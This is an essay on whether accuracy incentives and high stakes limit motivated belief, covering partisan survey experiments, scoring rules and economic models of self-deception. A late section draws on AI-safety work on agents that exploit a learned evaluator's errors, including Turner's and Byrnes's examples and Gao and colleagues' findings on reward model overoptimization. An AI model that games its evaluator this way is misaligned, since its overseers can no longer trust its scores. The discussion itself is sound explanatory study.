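# Accuracy incentives and high stakes as limits on motivated belief

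## What it means to pay for accurate beliefs

A motivated belief is shaped partly by what the person wants to be true, not only by the evidence. Supporters of a governing party tend to report a healthier economy than its opponents do, and people at risk of a serious disease often stay optimistic about their health. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have long argued over how deeply people hold such beliefs. One way to find out is to offer an accuracy incentive, a reward (usually money) for stating a belief that proves correct, and measure how much people's answers still favor what they want to be true.

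Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) recounts a national survey in 1988 that asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Over 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had got better, against about 30 percent of strong Democrats. Respondents lost nothing by answering wrongly, but many scholars took the gap to mean that the two parties' supporters perceive different economies.

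Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered money for correct answers to questions of this kind. In 2012 they recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them mark their answers on a line. One question was how the unemployment rate had changed between January 2009, when the Democrat Barack Obama took office, and February 2012. The line ran from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of four, and the true figure was a rise of half a point. When correct answers earned nothing, Democrats on average marked a rise of about 0.7 points and Republicans a rise of about 1.7. The partisan gap, which is the average difference between the answers of two parties' supporters to the same factual question, was 17 percent of the line.

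The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups and repeated the questions, adding two new ones. One group received a flat 50 cents regardless of their answers. Another group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer, set randomly for each person between 10 cents and a dollar. The gap on the Obama question was 8 percent of the line in the group paid for correct answers and 29 percent in the flat-fee group, though the latter figure is rough because the group was small.

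Small payments brought Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together but did not make them more accurate. Across all the questions, the average answer missed the correct one by 28 percent of the line's length in both the paid and unpaid groups.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The usual terms for this come from psychology. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the right conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular one.

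Evidence limits what people with a directional goal can believe. In Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their wish biases their search for material. A student who wants to believe in their future academic success may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why people with their personality do well. The student does not notice that their memory also contains material for the opposite case. If the evidence against the wish is strong enough, the student cannot build a persuasive case and has to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

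Experimenters typically create accuracy goals by making a wrong judgement more serious without making any one conclusion more attractive. They have told participants, for example, that they would have to justify their judgements to others, or that a judgement would affect the life of the person under assessment. In the many such studies that Kunda reviewed, participants relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. However, the warning helped only if it came before participants saw the material, and made no difference if it came afterwards, just before the judgement. It also did not help people who knew no better method, and the extra thought sometimes made judgements worse because people gave weight to irrelevant details.

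The point about timing is a concern for surveys that pay for accurate answers, because the offer comes long after people have taken in the relevant news. A more basic limitation is that participants in Kunda's accuracy studies mostly had no reason to prefer one answer to another. The results therefore show that accuracy goals reduce careless error, but not what happens when the wish to be right competes with the wish for a particular answer. Kunda noted that both wishes may have been present in one study, in which women analysed a man's dating decisions more carefully when they expected to date him. Presumably they also hoped to find that he liked women like themselves.

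A partisan gap does not prove a directional goal either. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, describe someone who is asked how inflation changed under Reagan but remembers only that Reagan was a Republican. A Republican who thinks Republicans generally govern well will guess that inflation fell, and a Democrat will guess that it rose. Both may be trying their hardest to be right, so paying them for correct answers would not close the gap and might widen it.

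### The stake in accuracy and the stake in the outcome

"High stakes" can mean a stake in accuracy or a stake in the outcome. A stake in accuracy is what a person loses by holding a wrong belief. A stake in the outcome is how much it matters to them which state of the world is true, whatever they believe. Paying someone a dollar for giving the right unemployment figure creates a small stake in accuracy but doesn't change their stake in the outcome.

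Voting is close to the opposite case, because a single vote almost never decides an election. A voter may care a great deal which party runs the economy well, but getting the facts wrong has almost no consequences for that voter. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument against Bullock and his co-authors at Econlib (2013), saying that real elections resemble the condition without incentives. If he is right, the finding that payment shrinks partisan gaps offers little reassurance to anyone worried about how people vote.

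People have more to lose from errors about their own household budget than from errors about the national economy. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding*, an analysis of daily Gallup surveys, found partisan answering most likely on questions about society as a whole and weaker on questions about personal finances. This fits the idea that a stake in accuracy restrains motivated belief. But people also know far more about their own bank balance than about the national economy, so we can't tell from this comparison whether stakes or knowledge explains the difference.

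Serious matters in private life often raise both the stake in being accurate and the stake in what turns out to be true. Suppose a person finds a lump that may be a treatable cancer. Mistakenly believing it is harmless could shorten their life by years, which is a reason to judge carefully. But the possibility of cancer is also frightening, which is a reason for wishful thinking, or judging an outcome more likely because one would gain from it or dreads the alternative. As the stakes rise, the pressure to be accurate does not necessarily grow faster than the pressure toward wishful thinking. An experiment that raises only the reward for accuracy is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to what the person with the lump will believe.

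Laboratory experiments can separate people's stake in being accurate from their stake in the outcome. Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed people one of two visual patterns and paid them a bonus for identifying it correctly. One of the patterns meant a possible electric shock or loss of money a few seconds later. People's answers had no effect on whether the shock or loss came, so pretending to have seen the safe pattern gave no protection. The researchers varied the stake in accuracy by changing the bonus, by factors of up to 200. In one experiment, they separately varied the stake in the outcome by changing the size of the loss.

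### How the payment works

The simplest scheme is a flat reward for a correct answer. Suppose a Republican thinks it 70 percent likely that unemployment fell under a Democratic president and 30 percent likely that it rose. With a dollar on offer, "fell" is worth 70 cents on average and "rose" 30 cents, so the loyal answer, "rose," costs 40 cents. If the same person thinks the two equally likely, each answer is worth 50 cents and the loyal answer costs nothing. Bullock and Gerber's team concluded from their model of survey answers that payment has the most effect on people who are fairly sure the convenient answer is false, and hardly any on people who are aware that they don't know the answer.

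A flat reward also doesn't reveal how confident people are. Someone who is 51 percent sure and someone who is 99 percent sure give the same answer and are paid the same. But under the definition Bullock and Lenz use, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible answers, and wishful thinking may well raise a person's confidence in an answer from 60 percent to 80 percent without changing which answer they think is more likely.

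To pay for a stated probability, researchers use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated number and the actual outcome into a payment. The best-known is the quadratic rule. Write *q* for the stated probability that an event will happen. With a prize of 10 dollars, the rule pays

- 10 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] dollars if the event happens,
- 10 × [1 − *q*²] dollars if it does not.

Someone who believes an event has a 60 percent chance of happening and reports that honestly earns 8.40 dollars if it happens and 6.40 if it does not, for an expected payment of 7.60 dollars (0.6 × 8.40 + 0.4 × 6.40). If the same person reports 80 percent, the payments are 9.60 and 3.60, which average 7.20, so exaggerating by 20 points costs 40 cents on average.

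| Stated probability | Payment if it happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment at a true belief of 60% | Cost of misstating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $0.10 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.60 | none |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.50 | $0.10 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $7.20 | $0.40 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $6.70 | $0.90 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $6.00 | $1.60 |

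If a person's true belief is *p* and they report *q*, their expected payment is 10 × (1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*²). This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the rule rewards honesty. Any other report lowers the expected payment by 10 × (*q* − *p*)². Because this loss depends on the square of the error, small exaggerations cost very little, and exaggerating by five percentage points costs an expected two and a half cents.

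Suppose each point of optimism gives a person one cent's worth of pleasure. Under the rule above, the person does best to overstate by five points, gaining five cents' worth of pleasure and losing two and a half cents of income. Doubling the prize halves the best overstatement to two and a half points, and no finite prize brings it to zero. Economic models of self-deception apply the same kind of trade-off to belief itself. A small bias that remains when people are paid for accuracy therefore does not show that they ignore incentives, because a small error loses them very little money.

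Another weakness of the quadratic rule in dollars is that people who dislike risk can make their income safer by reporting numbers nearer 50 percent, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens. Many experimenters now use a variant called the binarized scoring rule, in which the formula sets the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money. In principle, people then maximize their chance of winning by reporting what they really believe.

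Paying for accurate beliefs works less well in practice than in theory. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a method in which more accurate reports raised the chance of winning 8 dollars. They told students the exact probability that the computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it. When the true probability was 80 percent, reporting it honestly gave an 84 percent chance of the prize, and reporting 70 percent gave an 83 percent chance. That ten-point error lowered a student's expected winnings by about 8 cents. Students who saw the details of the payments gave more false reports than students who did not, and the false reports drifted towards the middle of the scale. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), the same researchers concluded that the most popular methods of paying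 for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

Payment schemes that draw reports towards the middle can mislead research on wishful thinking. If someone's wishful belief is 80 percent and the scheme leads them to report 70, the scheme appears to have reduced their bias, even though they still believe 80 percent and are only hedging.

Even when people are paid for accuracy, other motives can affect the beliefs they report. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli studied a method that lets people choose between betting on their own performance and betting on a lottery. Participants overstated their belief in themselves by 18 percent because they preferred the prize to depend on their own performance. The researchers estimated that such motives accounted for at least 68 percent of what would normally be taken for overconfidence. Some of what looks like flattering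 self-belief, even with money at stake, may therefore be a preference for control.

### What a payment could change

Payment could change an answer in four ways. It could lead people to report a belief they held all along. It could make them think harder. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the bonus for identifying a pattern, participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating more. It could change what people recall, if they keep searching their memory after the first convenient fact comes to mind. Or it could change what they believe, so that they would still give the new answer, and act on it, after the payments ended. The total change in answers does not show how much each of these contributed, and it takes further experiments to separate people who misreport their beliefs from people who reason their way to an answer they like.

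What we can learn from the experiments about life outside them depends on how much payment changes what people believe and how much it only changes what they report. If payment only gets people to report beliefs they already held, then much apparent self-deception was never belief, and we learn little about how to correct the real thing. If it makes people think and remember more evenhandedly, then consequences may restrain motivated belief wherever more thought can uncover the truth. The broader question is whether real consequences restrain beliefs that people hold partly because they feel good. The hardest case is someone who sincerely holds a comforting belief, has a lot to lose if it is wrong, and dreads learning the truth.

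## Economic models of how much self-deception pays

Many economists treat motivated belief as a trade-off between the comfort or motivation a rosy belief gives now and the worse decisions it leads to later. If the mind balances the two, people should deceive themselves less when they have more to lose from a mistake. In a lecture titled *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (2014), Bénabou described motivated beliefs as resistant to evidence but responsive to costs, benefits and stakes.

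George Akerlof and William Dickens built an early model of this kind in 1982, about workers in dangerous jobs. In Brunnermeier and Parker's summary (*Optimal Expectations*, 2005), workers start with accurate beliefs and choose an industry knowing that, once in the job, they will play down its hazards to spare themselves fear. A worker who no longer feels afraid may then not bother with safety equipment, and so accepts a greater risk of injury in exchange for peace of mind.

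### Comfort and drive

Brunnermeier and Parker's model is based on anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread a person feels now about what they expect later. In a simple version, someone invests money in one period and spends the proceeds in the next. Their well-being is the average of two amounts: the happiness they expect given their own beliefs, and the happiness they should expect given the true probabilities. The best belief maximizes this average. Optimism raises the first amount but lowers the second, because the person bases their investment decisions on optimistic beliefs.

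In this model, a little optimism is nearly always beneficial, because small departures from the best decision do almost no harm, while even slight optimism brings a larger gain in pleasure. For the same reason, no finite prize removed all the bias in the earlier scoring-rule example.

The same reasoning explains why people buy lottery tickets. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people can misjudge the odds of a possible event but cannot believe in an impossible one, so nobody can look forward to winning without a ticket. A ticket loses money on average, but it is cheap and lets the buyer overestimate the chance of a very large prize.

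Brunnermeier and Parker also suggest that people might reach this balance by approaching a problem optimistically, then thinking harder about it if a mistake would have serious consequences. As support, they cite the very accurate predictions of weather forecasters and people who publish betting odds. This is weak evidence for the effect of stakes, since weather forecasters also have much better information than most people and usually little reason to prefer one kind of weather.

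In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2002 model, bias is useful for a different reason, because confidence helps people persevere. Suppose a student has a 60 percent chance of passing a course and decides in advance that it is worth taking if the chance is above 50 percent. Each evening, though, the work feels harder than expected, and the student will carry on only if the chance seems to be at least 70 percent. The student will drop the course if their belief is accurate, but will finish it, as they had wanted to, if they believe the chance is 75 percent.

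In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, any change in behavior that optimism causes is a loss, whereas this student benefits from optimism only through such a change. Overconfidence harms the student only when it leads to a bad choice, such as spending a year on a course with a 20 percent chance of success. So if the qualification becomes more valuable, the student has more to gain from persevering and might do better with more overconfidence. The prediction that higher stakes shrink bias is clearest when people distort their beliefs for comfort.

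### A formula for wishful thinking

Engelmann and colleagues put the comfort version into a formula for their experiments, in which people identified a visual pattern that might mean a coming electric shock. Let *d* be how far a person shifts their belief towards the safe pattern. The shift has one benefit and two costs:

- It relieves dread by *sqZd*, where *s* is the weight the person puts on dread, *q* is the chance of a shock if the threatening pattern appeared, and *Z* is how bad the shock is.
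- It lowers the person's expected winnings by ½*Md*², where *M* is the prize for accuracy.
- It takes mental effort of *Ld*², because people find it hard to talk themselves out of what they saw. *L* is larger when the evidence is clearer.

The person does best at the point where a little more relief is worth exactly what it costs. That happens when *sqZ* = (*M* + 2*L*)*d*, so *d* = *sqZ* / (*M* + 2*L*). Engelmann's team defined wishful thinking, *W*, as the difference between people's belief in the right answer when that answer is safe and when it is threatening. The shift raises the former and lowers the latter, so *W* is twice *d*:

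*W* = 2*sqZ* / (*M* + 2*L*)

For a person with an *sqZ* of 2 and an *L* of 5, a prize of 1 makes *W* equal to 4/11, or 0.36. If this person would be 70 percent sure of the right answer if they had nothing to fear, they are 88 percent sure when the right answer is safe and 52 percent sure when it is threatening. Raising the prize to 20 cuts *W* to 4/30, or 0.13, and moves the two beliefs to about 77 and 63 percent.

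For someone with ten times the dread and ten times the mental cost (*sqZ* = 20 and *L* = 50), the same increase in the prize lowers *W* only from 0.40 to 0.33.

| Prize for accuracy (*M*) | *W* when *sqZ* = 2 and *L* = 5 | *W* when *sqZ* = 20 and *L* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Without a prize the two people are equally biased, so an experimenter could not tell them apart. With a prize of 20, one loses two-thirds of the bias and the other loses a sixth. A small experiment could easily miss the smaller change. An experiment that finds no effect of payment therefore need not refute the model, because the prizes may have been small compared with the mental cost that was already limiting the bias.

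This defence is a little too convenient, because nobody measures *L* directly and a researcher can always assume a larger value after a disappointing result. Varying the size of the threatened harm is a stricter test. *W* is proportional to *Z* whatever the value of *L*, so a loss fifty times as large should produce fifty times the bias, up to the limit of how far beliefs can shift. Engelmann and colleagues raised a threatened loss from 10 pence to 5 pounds and found no significant increase in wishful thinking, which a large *L* cannot explain. Perhaps dread does not grow in proportion to the money, and most of it comes from the prospect of losing anything at all.

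A prize could also work indirectly. If it makes people look more carefully, and doing so makes the evidence clearer, *L* goes up. Suppose the person in the first example responds to the prize of 20 with enough effort to raise *L* from 5 to 15. *W* then falls to 0.08 instead of 0.13. Engelmann's team added this route in a revised version of the model. It implies that payment works better on questions where effort makes the evidence clearer.

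The researchers also considered that people may enjoy looking forward to the accuracy prize. Self-deceived people expect to win it, so the prize then does less to keep their beliefs accurate. People may also brace themselves for bad news, because a shock hurts less when they expect it. That motive pushes beliefs towards pessimism, so an experiment measures the net effect of this motive and the opposing pull towards optimism.

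### Mayraz's theory of payoff-dependent belief

In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Mayraz tested the cost-benefit view against a theory of his own in which nobody weighs anything. A person's wishes leak into their judgement of what is likely, and the cost of being wrong has no influence on how much. In his model, a person starts with the probability that the evidence supports for each possible outcome, multiplies it by a factor that grows with how good the outcome would be for them, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, the distorted probability of an outcome is proportional to

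*p* × e^(*ψf*)

where *p* is the undistorted probability, *f* is the person's payoff from that outcome, and *ψ* (psi) is how optimistic the person is. Optimists have a positive *ψ*, realists have a *ψ* of zero, and pessimists have a negative one. Mayraz assumes that each person has the same *ψ* in every area of life.

Suppose someone is so afraid that a lump is cancer that the formula halves the odds. If the evidence supports a 50 percent chance of cancer, they believe 33 percent. If it supports 90 percent, they believe 82, and if it supports 99 percent, they believe 98. The fear is equally strong each time, but it lowers the belief by 17 percentage points when the evidence is balanced and by only one when the evidence is almost conclusive. The harm they would suffer from a missed diagnosis affects the result only by making cancer worse to contemplate.

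Mayraz also worked out what each theory implies for people who predict a price and gain if it is high. The theories share much of their algebra. Write *κ* (kappa) for how much the person gains from each unit of price, *σ*² for the variance of their undistorted belief (a measure of how uncertain they are), and *α* (alpha) for the size of the accuracy bonus. Then the bias in the predicted price is proportional to

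- *κσ*² / *α* in Brunnermeier and Parker's model,
- *κσ*² in Mayraz's.

In both Brunnermeier and Parker's model and Mayraz's, the bias doubles if either the person's potential gain or the variance doubles. The models differ only in the effect of the bonus for accuracy. If the bonus becomes five times as large, the bias should fall to a fifth in Brunnermeier and Parker's model and stay the same in Mayraz's. When Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5 in an experiment, he found no fall in the bias and rejected the one-fifth prediction.

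That prediction, however, assumes that changing one's mind takes no effort. Setting *L* to zero in Engelmann's formula gives the same inverse relation between prize and bias. With *L* at 50, raising the prize from 1 to 5 reduces *W* by only 4 percent. Brunnermeier and Parker presented their effort-free version as a simplification and noted that one could add penalties for beliefs that stray far from reality. Mayraz's result counts against the simplified version, but it is compatible with a trade-off in which changing one's mind takes a lot of effort.

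If Mayraz is right, important decisions made on poor evidence, such as many in financial markets, should be among the most biased. He adds that people with a lot at stake have good reason to get better information, which would reduce their bias whether or not they intended it to. How much this helps depends on whether good information exists. Mayraz proposes judging that by whether informed experts agree, and points out that they often don't in war, politics and finance.

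### Rational irrationality

If people are less biased when bias harms them more, they should be most biased where it harms them least. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan argues that this is in politics. According to his theory of rational irrationality, people like some beliefs better than others, as they do with food or clothes, and they indulge in more false belief when it does them less harm.

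Suppose policy A is worth 10,000 dollars more to a voter than policy B, but the voter wrongly believes B is better and votes for it. The mistake costs the voter 10,000 dollars only if that vote decides the outcome. The expected cost is therefore *pD*, where *D* is the 10,000 dollars and *p* is the chance of casting the deciding vote. If *p* is one in ten million, the expected cost is a tenth of a cent. Few people would re-examine a cherished belief to save so little. If millions of voters make the same mistake, all of them may get the worse policy, but no single voter could have prevented it by thinking harder.

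According to an older theory, rational ignorance, voters don't study politics because the effort would gain them nothing. Caplan objects that people who know they are ignorant ought to be unsure, but many voters are very sure of their uninformed opinions. In his theory, these voters avoid the truth because they enjoy what they already believe.

How irrational voters are depends on their tastes. Caplan compares them to diners at an all-you-can-eat buffet, who stop when they are full. He is particularly interested in people who would give up nearly all their irrationality if it cost them a little money. Their character and intelligence stay the same, but they are sensible when they shop or look for work and unreasonable when they vote. Small payments brought Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers closer together, as one would expect of such people if their original answers were sincere.

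Caplan's most striking case is Stalin's treatment of science. Marxist philosophers objected to genetics, and Stalin backed the quack biologist Trofim Lysenko. As a result, thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts. The philosophers also objected to relativity and quantum mechanics. When Lavrentiy Beria, the political head of the Soviet atomic project, asked its scientific leader Igor Kurchatov about these objections, Kurchatov replied that rejecting the theories would mean rejecting the bomb. The authorities then abruptly cancelled a conference meant to start a purge of physics. In Caplan's view, Stalin sincerely believed in Marxism but became more objective when dogma threatened something he badly wanted.

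The story has other explanations. Stalin may have cared less about doctrine than he claimed, or Kurchatov's answer may have told the leadership something it did not know. Caplan's everyday example of a person who is "sure" of a prediction until someone offers a bet also has more than one explanation. He thinks the offer makes people reconsider and sincerely change their minds, but it could instead make them admit doubts they had all along. Caplan himself says that such examples cannot prove the theory.

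### The objection that nobody chooses a belief

Many critics do not believe that anyone could choose to be biased. In an online exchange, Caplan (2006, *Why Not Irrationality*) quoted the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman's objection that nobody can believe something they know is false, whatever the incentive. To choose a bias, a person would apparently have to find out the truth, weigh the comfort of denying it against the disadvantages, and then forget what they had found.

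Caplan replied that people can reach the beliefs they want by relaxing their standards. They accept welcome conclusions hastily and look for flaws in unwelcome ones, without ever believing something they know to be false. In his book he describes the process as mostly unspoken, like the steps of getting into a car and driving off. By default, people believe what feels best, but they watch for questions where a mistake would seriously harm them and think more carefully about those. This seems psychologically possible, because a person can know that a question matters without knowing the answer.

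In *The very idea of rational irrationality*, Paulson (2023) argues that this reply is not enough. Caplan explains voters' beliefs by showing that they make sense given what voters want. Paulson thinks such an explanation works only if a fully rational voter could go through the reasoning openly and still hold the belief.

Paulson compares the voter to someone in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next day that will make them ill, and pays whether or not they drink it. But a person who knows they will have no reason to drink tomorrow cannot sincerely intend to, because deciding to intend and deciding to drink are the same decision. Paulson argues that believing a policy is best likewise commits a person to the policy, so nobody can coherently judge the belief by its pleasant effects and the policy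 by its harmful ones. He thinks leaving this reasoning unspoken does not help, because it only hides from voters a line of thought that would fail if they examined it.

Paulson's argument is a serious problem for the claim that biased voters are rational, but it matters much less to the prediction that bias shrinks as errors become more harmful. Paulson distinguishes theories that explain behavior as rational from those that assume rationality only to predict what people will do. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process behind their model as "hardwired and subconscious" and assume that people cannot tell that their beliefs are biased. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Bénabou and Tirole likewise describe the trade-off as usually implicit. A mental process can respond to the harm errors cause without anyone choosing the result, just as people flinch from a fast-moving object without deciding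 to.

Dropping the assumption that people choose their beliefs weakens the theory, though. A rational chooser would weigh the benefits of self-deception exactly against its harms, but an automatic process might respond to harms only roughly, or only to those that are easy to notice. The belief could also mislead the process that is supposed to check it. Someone who feels sure that a lump is harmless sees little danger in putting off a doctor's appointment, so nothing prompts them to think harder.

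### Where the predictions differ

The models can be compared by changing one thing at a time and leaving the others as they are.

| Model | Larger prize for accuracy | More ambiguous evidence | Larger stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunnermeier and Parker, as Mayraz applies it | Bias falls in inverse proportion | Bias grows | Bias grows in proportion |
| Engelmann and colleagues | Bias falls, but slowly if the mental cost is high | Bias grows | Bias grows in proportion |
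| Mayraz | No change | Bias grows | Bias grows in proportion |

All three models predict more bias when the evidence is ambiguous or the stake in the outcome is larger. Finding either effect shows that an experiment can detect wishful thinking, but not which model is right. Only the effect of the prize for accuracy distinguishes Mayraz's theory from the other two, and even then a high mental cost can make Engelmann's model look much like his. Caplan's theory agrees with the cost-benefit models about the prize and makes no definite prediction about ambiguity or the stake in the outcome.

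Outside the laboratory, the dread and the prize often grow together, and the models then differ more sharply. In the earlier example, *sqZ* is 2, *L* is 5 and the prize is 20. If the dread and the prize both become ten times as large, *W* rises from 0.13 to 0.19, because the mental cost stays the same and so matters less by comparison. Without any mental cost, *W* would be 0.20 both before and after.

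In Mayraz's model, the same change means that a fear that had halved a patient's perceived odds of cancer now divides them by 1,024. A patient whose evidence supports a 99 percent chance of cancer would then believe the chance is 9 percent. Since most people do not dismiss a near-certain diagnosis, the formula probably cannot hold over such a wide range of stakes. But even in the cost-benefit models, larger stakes reduce wishful thinking only if the harm from error grows faster than the dread, or if people use the extra motivation to get clearer evidence.

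## The brain's learned evaluator and its correction by outcomes

Cost-benefit models predict less self-deception when errors do more harm, but they don't explain how a mind would detect the harm. According to another theory, based on how brains learn, people judge their own thoughts with a learned evaluator, the part of a mind or machine that predicts from experience how good a thought, plan or output is. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, which can let a comforting thought survive. If this is right, the accuracy of people's beliefs depends less on the current stakes than on how often outcomes have corrected similar beliefs before.

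### How the brain grades a thought

Some of the best evidence for a learned evaluator comes from monkeys. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* recounts experiments in which Wolfram Schultz's group recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw a visual cue and then received a treat. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the extra dopamine came with the cue instead of the treat. If the treat didn't come, the neurons fired less than usual. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognized this pattern from temporal-difference learning, a computer science method. In this method, a "critic" predicts future rewards and adjusts its predictions when events turn out better or worse than expected, while an "actor" uses the predictions to choose what to do.

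Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies the same idea to thoughts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns during an animal's lifetime, and a steering subsystem, which he says consists mostly of innate circuits. The learning subsystem produces a thought and predicts how well things will go. Byrnes calls the result valence, roughly the feeling that an idea is good or bad. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and can guide action, while one with negative valence is soon replaced by another.

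Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing good has happened yet, so the innate circuits rely on the learned prediction that something will. Putting on the sweater provides evidence, and any mismatch between the expected and actual comfort adjusts the evaluator. But many beliefs aren't tested this quickly. Someone who decides that a lump is harmless feels better at once, and may feel nothing that contradicts the belief for months.

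The monkey experiments support only part of this account. They show that brains learn to predict treats, but not that people keep or drop beliefs by the same process.

### Why people don't believe whatever feels good

In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes explains why people don't open their wallets all day hoping to find them full of cash, even if pleasant thoughts persist. The brain also learns to predict sensory input, and it corrects those predictions whether or not the result is pleasant. Looking inside an empty wallet is enough to change the belief that it is full.

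However, people choose which evidence to look at. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He could not just decide to believe it, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking about how he had chosen them. His brain would then learn from the stories in the ordinary way, and he would sincerely believe the claim.

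The same thing can happen in thought alone. People trying to work out how to open a coconut keep going because the thought of the open coconut is attractive, but people trying to work out how their own design might fail tend to give up easily because the thought of failure is unpleasant. Kunda's student, who recalls successes more readily than failures, may be doing the same.

Byrnes accepts that worry is a counterexample to his general rule. A parent whose child misses a curfew may imagine one disaster after another, even though each thought is unpleasant. He suggests that anxiety holds attention on the subject involuntarily, much as a bad itch does. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the theory's predictions. A patient's fear of cancer could lead to avoiding the subject or to thinking about nothing else, and the theory gives no clear way to predict which.

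### Plans chosen to please a grader

An agent that searches for the highest possible score from an evaluator is also searching for the evaluator's mistakes. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard. One version of the son cares about working hard, and another cares only about what his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second son gets cleverer, he discovers that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher.

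Turner does not think people usually live this way. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but he is trying to have fun. He would turn down a plan that merely tricked him into expecting fun.

Byrnes objected that Turner had conflated two situations. He argued that everyone's thoughts pass through an evaluator, because people do what they feel motivated to do, but only a hedonist deliberately aims at the good feeling itself. He thought the real danger came from simple, unchanging evaluators that have to judge a vast range of strange plans. He also doubted that sincere values remove the problem, because an agent that sincerely wants diamonds may be mistaken about what a diamond is. To that agent, a plan that exploits the mistake is just a clever way to make diamonds.

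After talking with Byrnes, Turner concluded that his own unclear writing had caused much of their apparent disagreement. He clarified that his criticism applied only when the agent mainly or solely pursues the evaluator's score. They still differ in emphasis: Turner stresses what an agent is trying to achieve, while Byrnes stresses how good the agent's evaluator is and whether the evaluator keeps learning.

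Byrnes's point matters more for motivated belief. Evaluator exploitation means selecting thoughts or outputs that score well because the learned evaluator misjudges them. A person can do this without seeking comfort, by considering several thoughts and keeping the one that seems best. Turner allows for a mild form of it. For example, he might pass over the best of three research projects because he was grumpy when he considered it. But he expects such errors to stay small when people compare only a few ordinary options.

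### An illustration with numbers

A made-up example shows how selection turns random error into bias. Suppose a person considers several candidate beliefs. The evaluator's score for each belief is the sum of its merit and an error, where merit is how well the belief would really serve the person. Merit and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The person keeps the belief with the highest score.

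The top scorer among 10 candidates scores about 2.2 units above average, and the top scorer among 100 scores about 3.5 above. Half of each figure is error. A candidate picked at random would have no error on average, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the top scorer.

Halving the spread of the error cuts the error in the best of 100 from about 1.8 to 0.6. It falls by more than half because the error's share of a high score depends on its variance, the square of the spread. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule:

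error's share = variance of error / (variance of merit + variance of error)

With equal spreads, the share is 1/2. With the error's spread halved, it is 0.25/1.25, or one-fifth.

| Candidates considered | Merit of the chosen belief | Error in its score | Merit with the error's spread halved | Error with its spread halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
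| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

In this example, considering more candidates makes the person more overconfident but still leads to better beliefs. It can lead to worse beliefs if a few candidates have very large errors. Suppose one belief in a hundred is so soothing that it scores 10, although its merit is −1. With 10 candidates, the chosen belief has an average merit of about 0.9. With 100, at least one soothing belief appears 63 percent of the time, and the average merit drops to about zero. With 1,000, one almost always appears, and the person would do better to pick at random.

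Wishful errors, like soothing beliefs, are probably more systematic than random, because the same pleasant feature can raise the evaluator's score for many false thoughts. If so, a long search for reasons not to worry could do more harm than a hasty judgement.

### Incentives and corrections

An incentive is a promise that a person knows about before making a judgement. A ground-truth correction is an error signal from actual outcomes that changes the learned evaluator. It arrives after the judgement that led to it, so it can improve only later judgements.

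If a patient already feels sure that a lump is harmless, offering them 100 dollars to judge correctly whether it is cancer gives them little reason to doubt. A biopsy that finds cancer will change the patient's belief about this lump, but it corrects the brain's learned evaluator only if the thought "it's probably nothing" feels less convincing the next time something seems wrong.

Incentives can still work in this theory, but their effect depends on earlier corrections. A bonus makes checking more attractive to someone who knows how to check and has learned that it leads to better outcomes. Someone who has never caught themselves in a comforting mistake has less reason to make the effort to look for one. Mayraz's finding that a larger bonus did not reduce bias fits this account as well as it fits the explanation that avoiding bias is mentally demanding.

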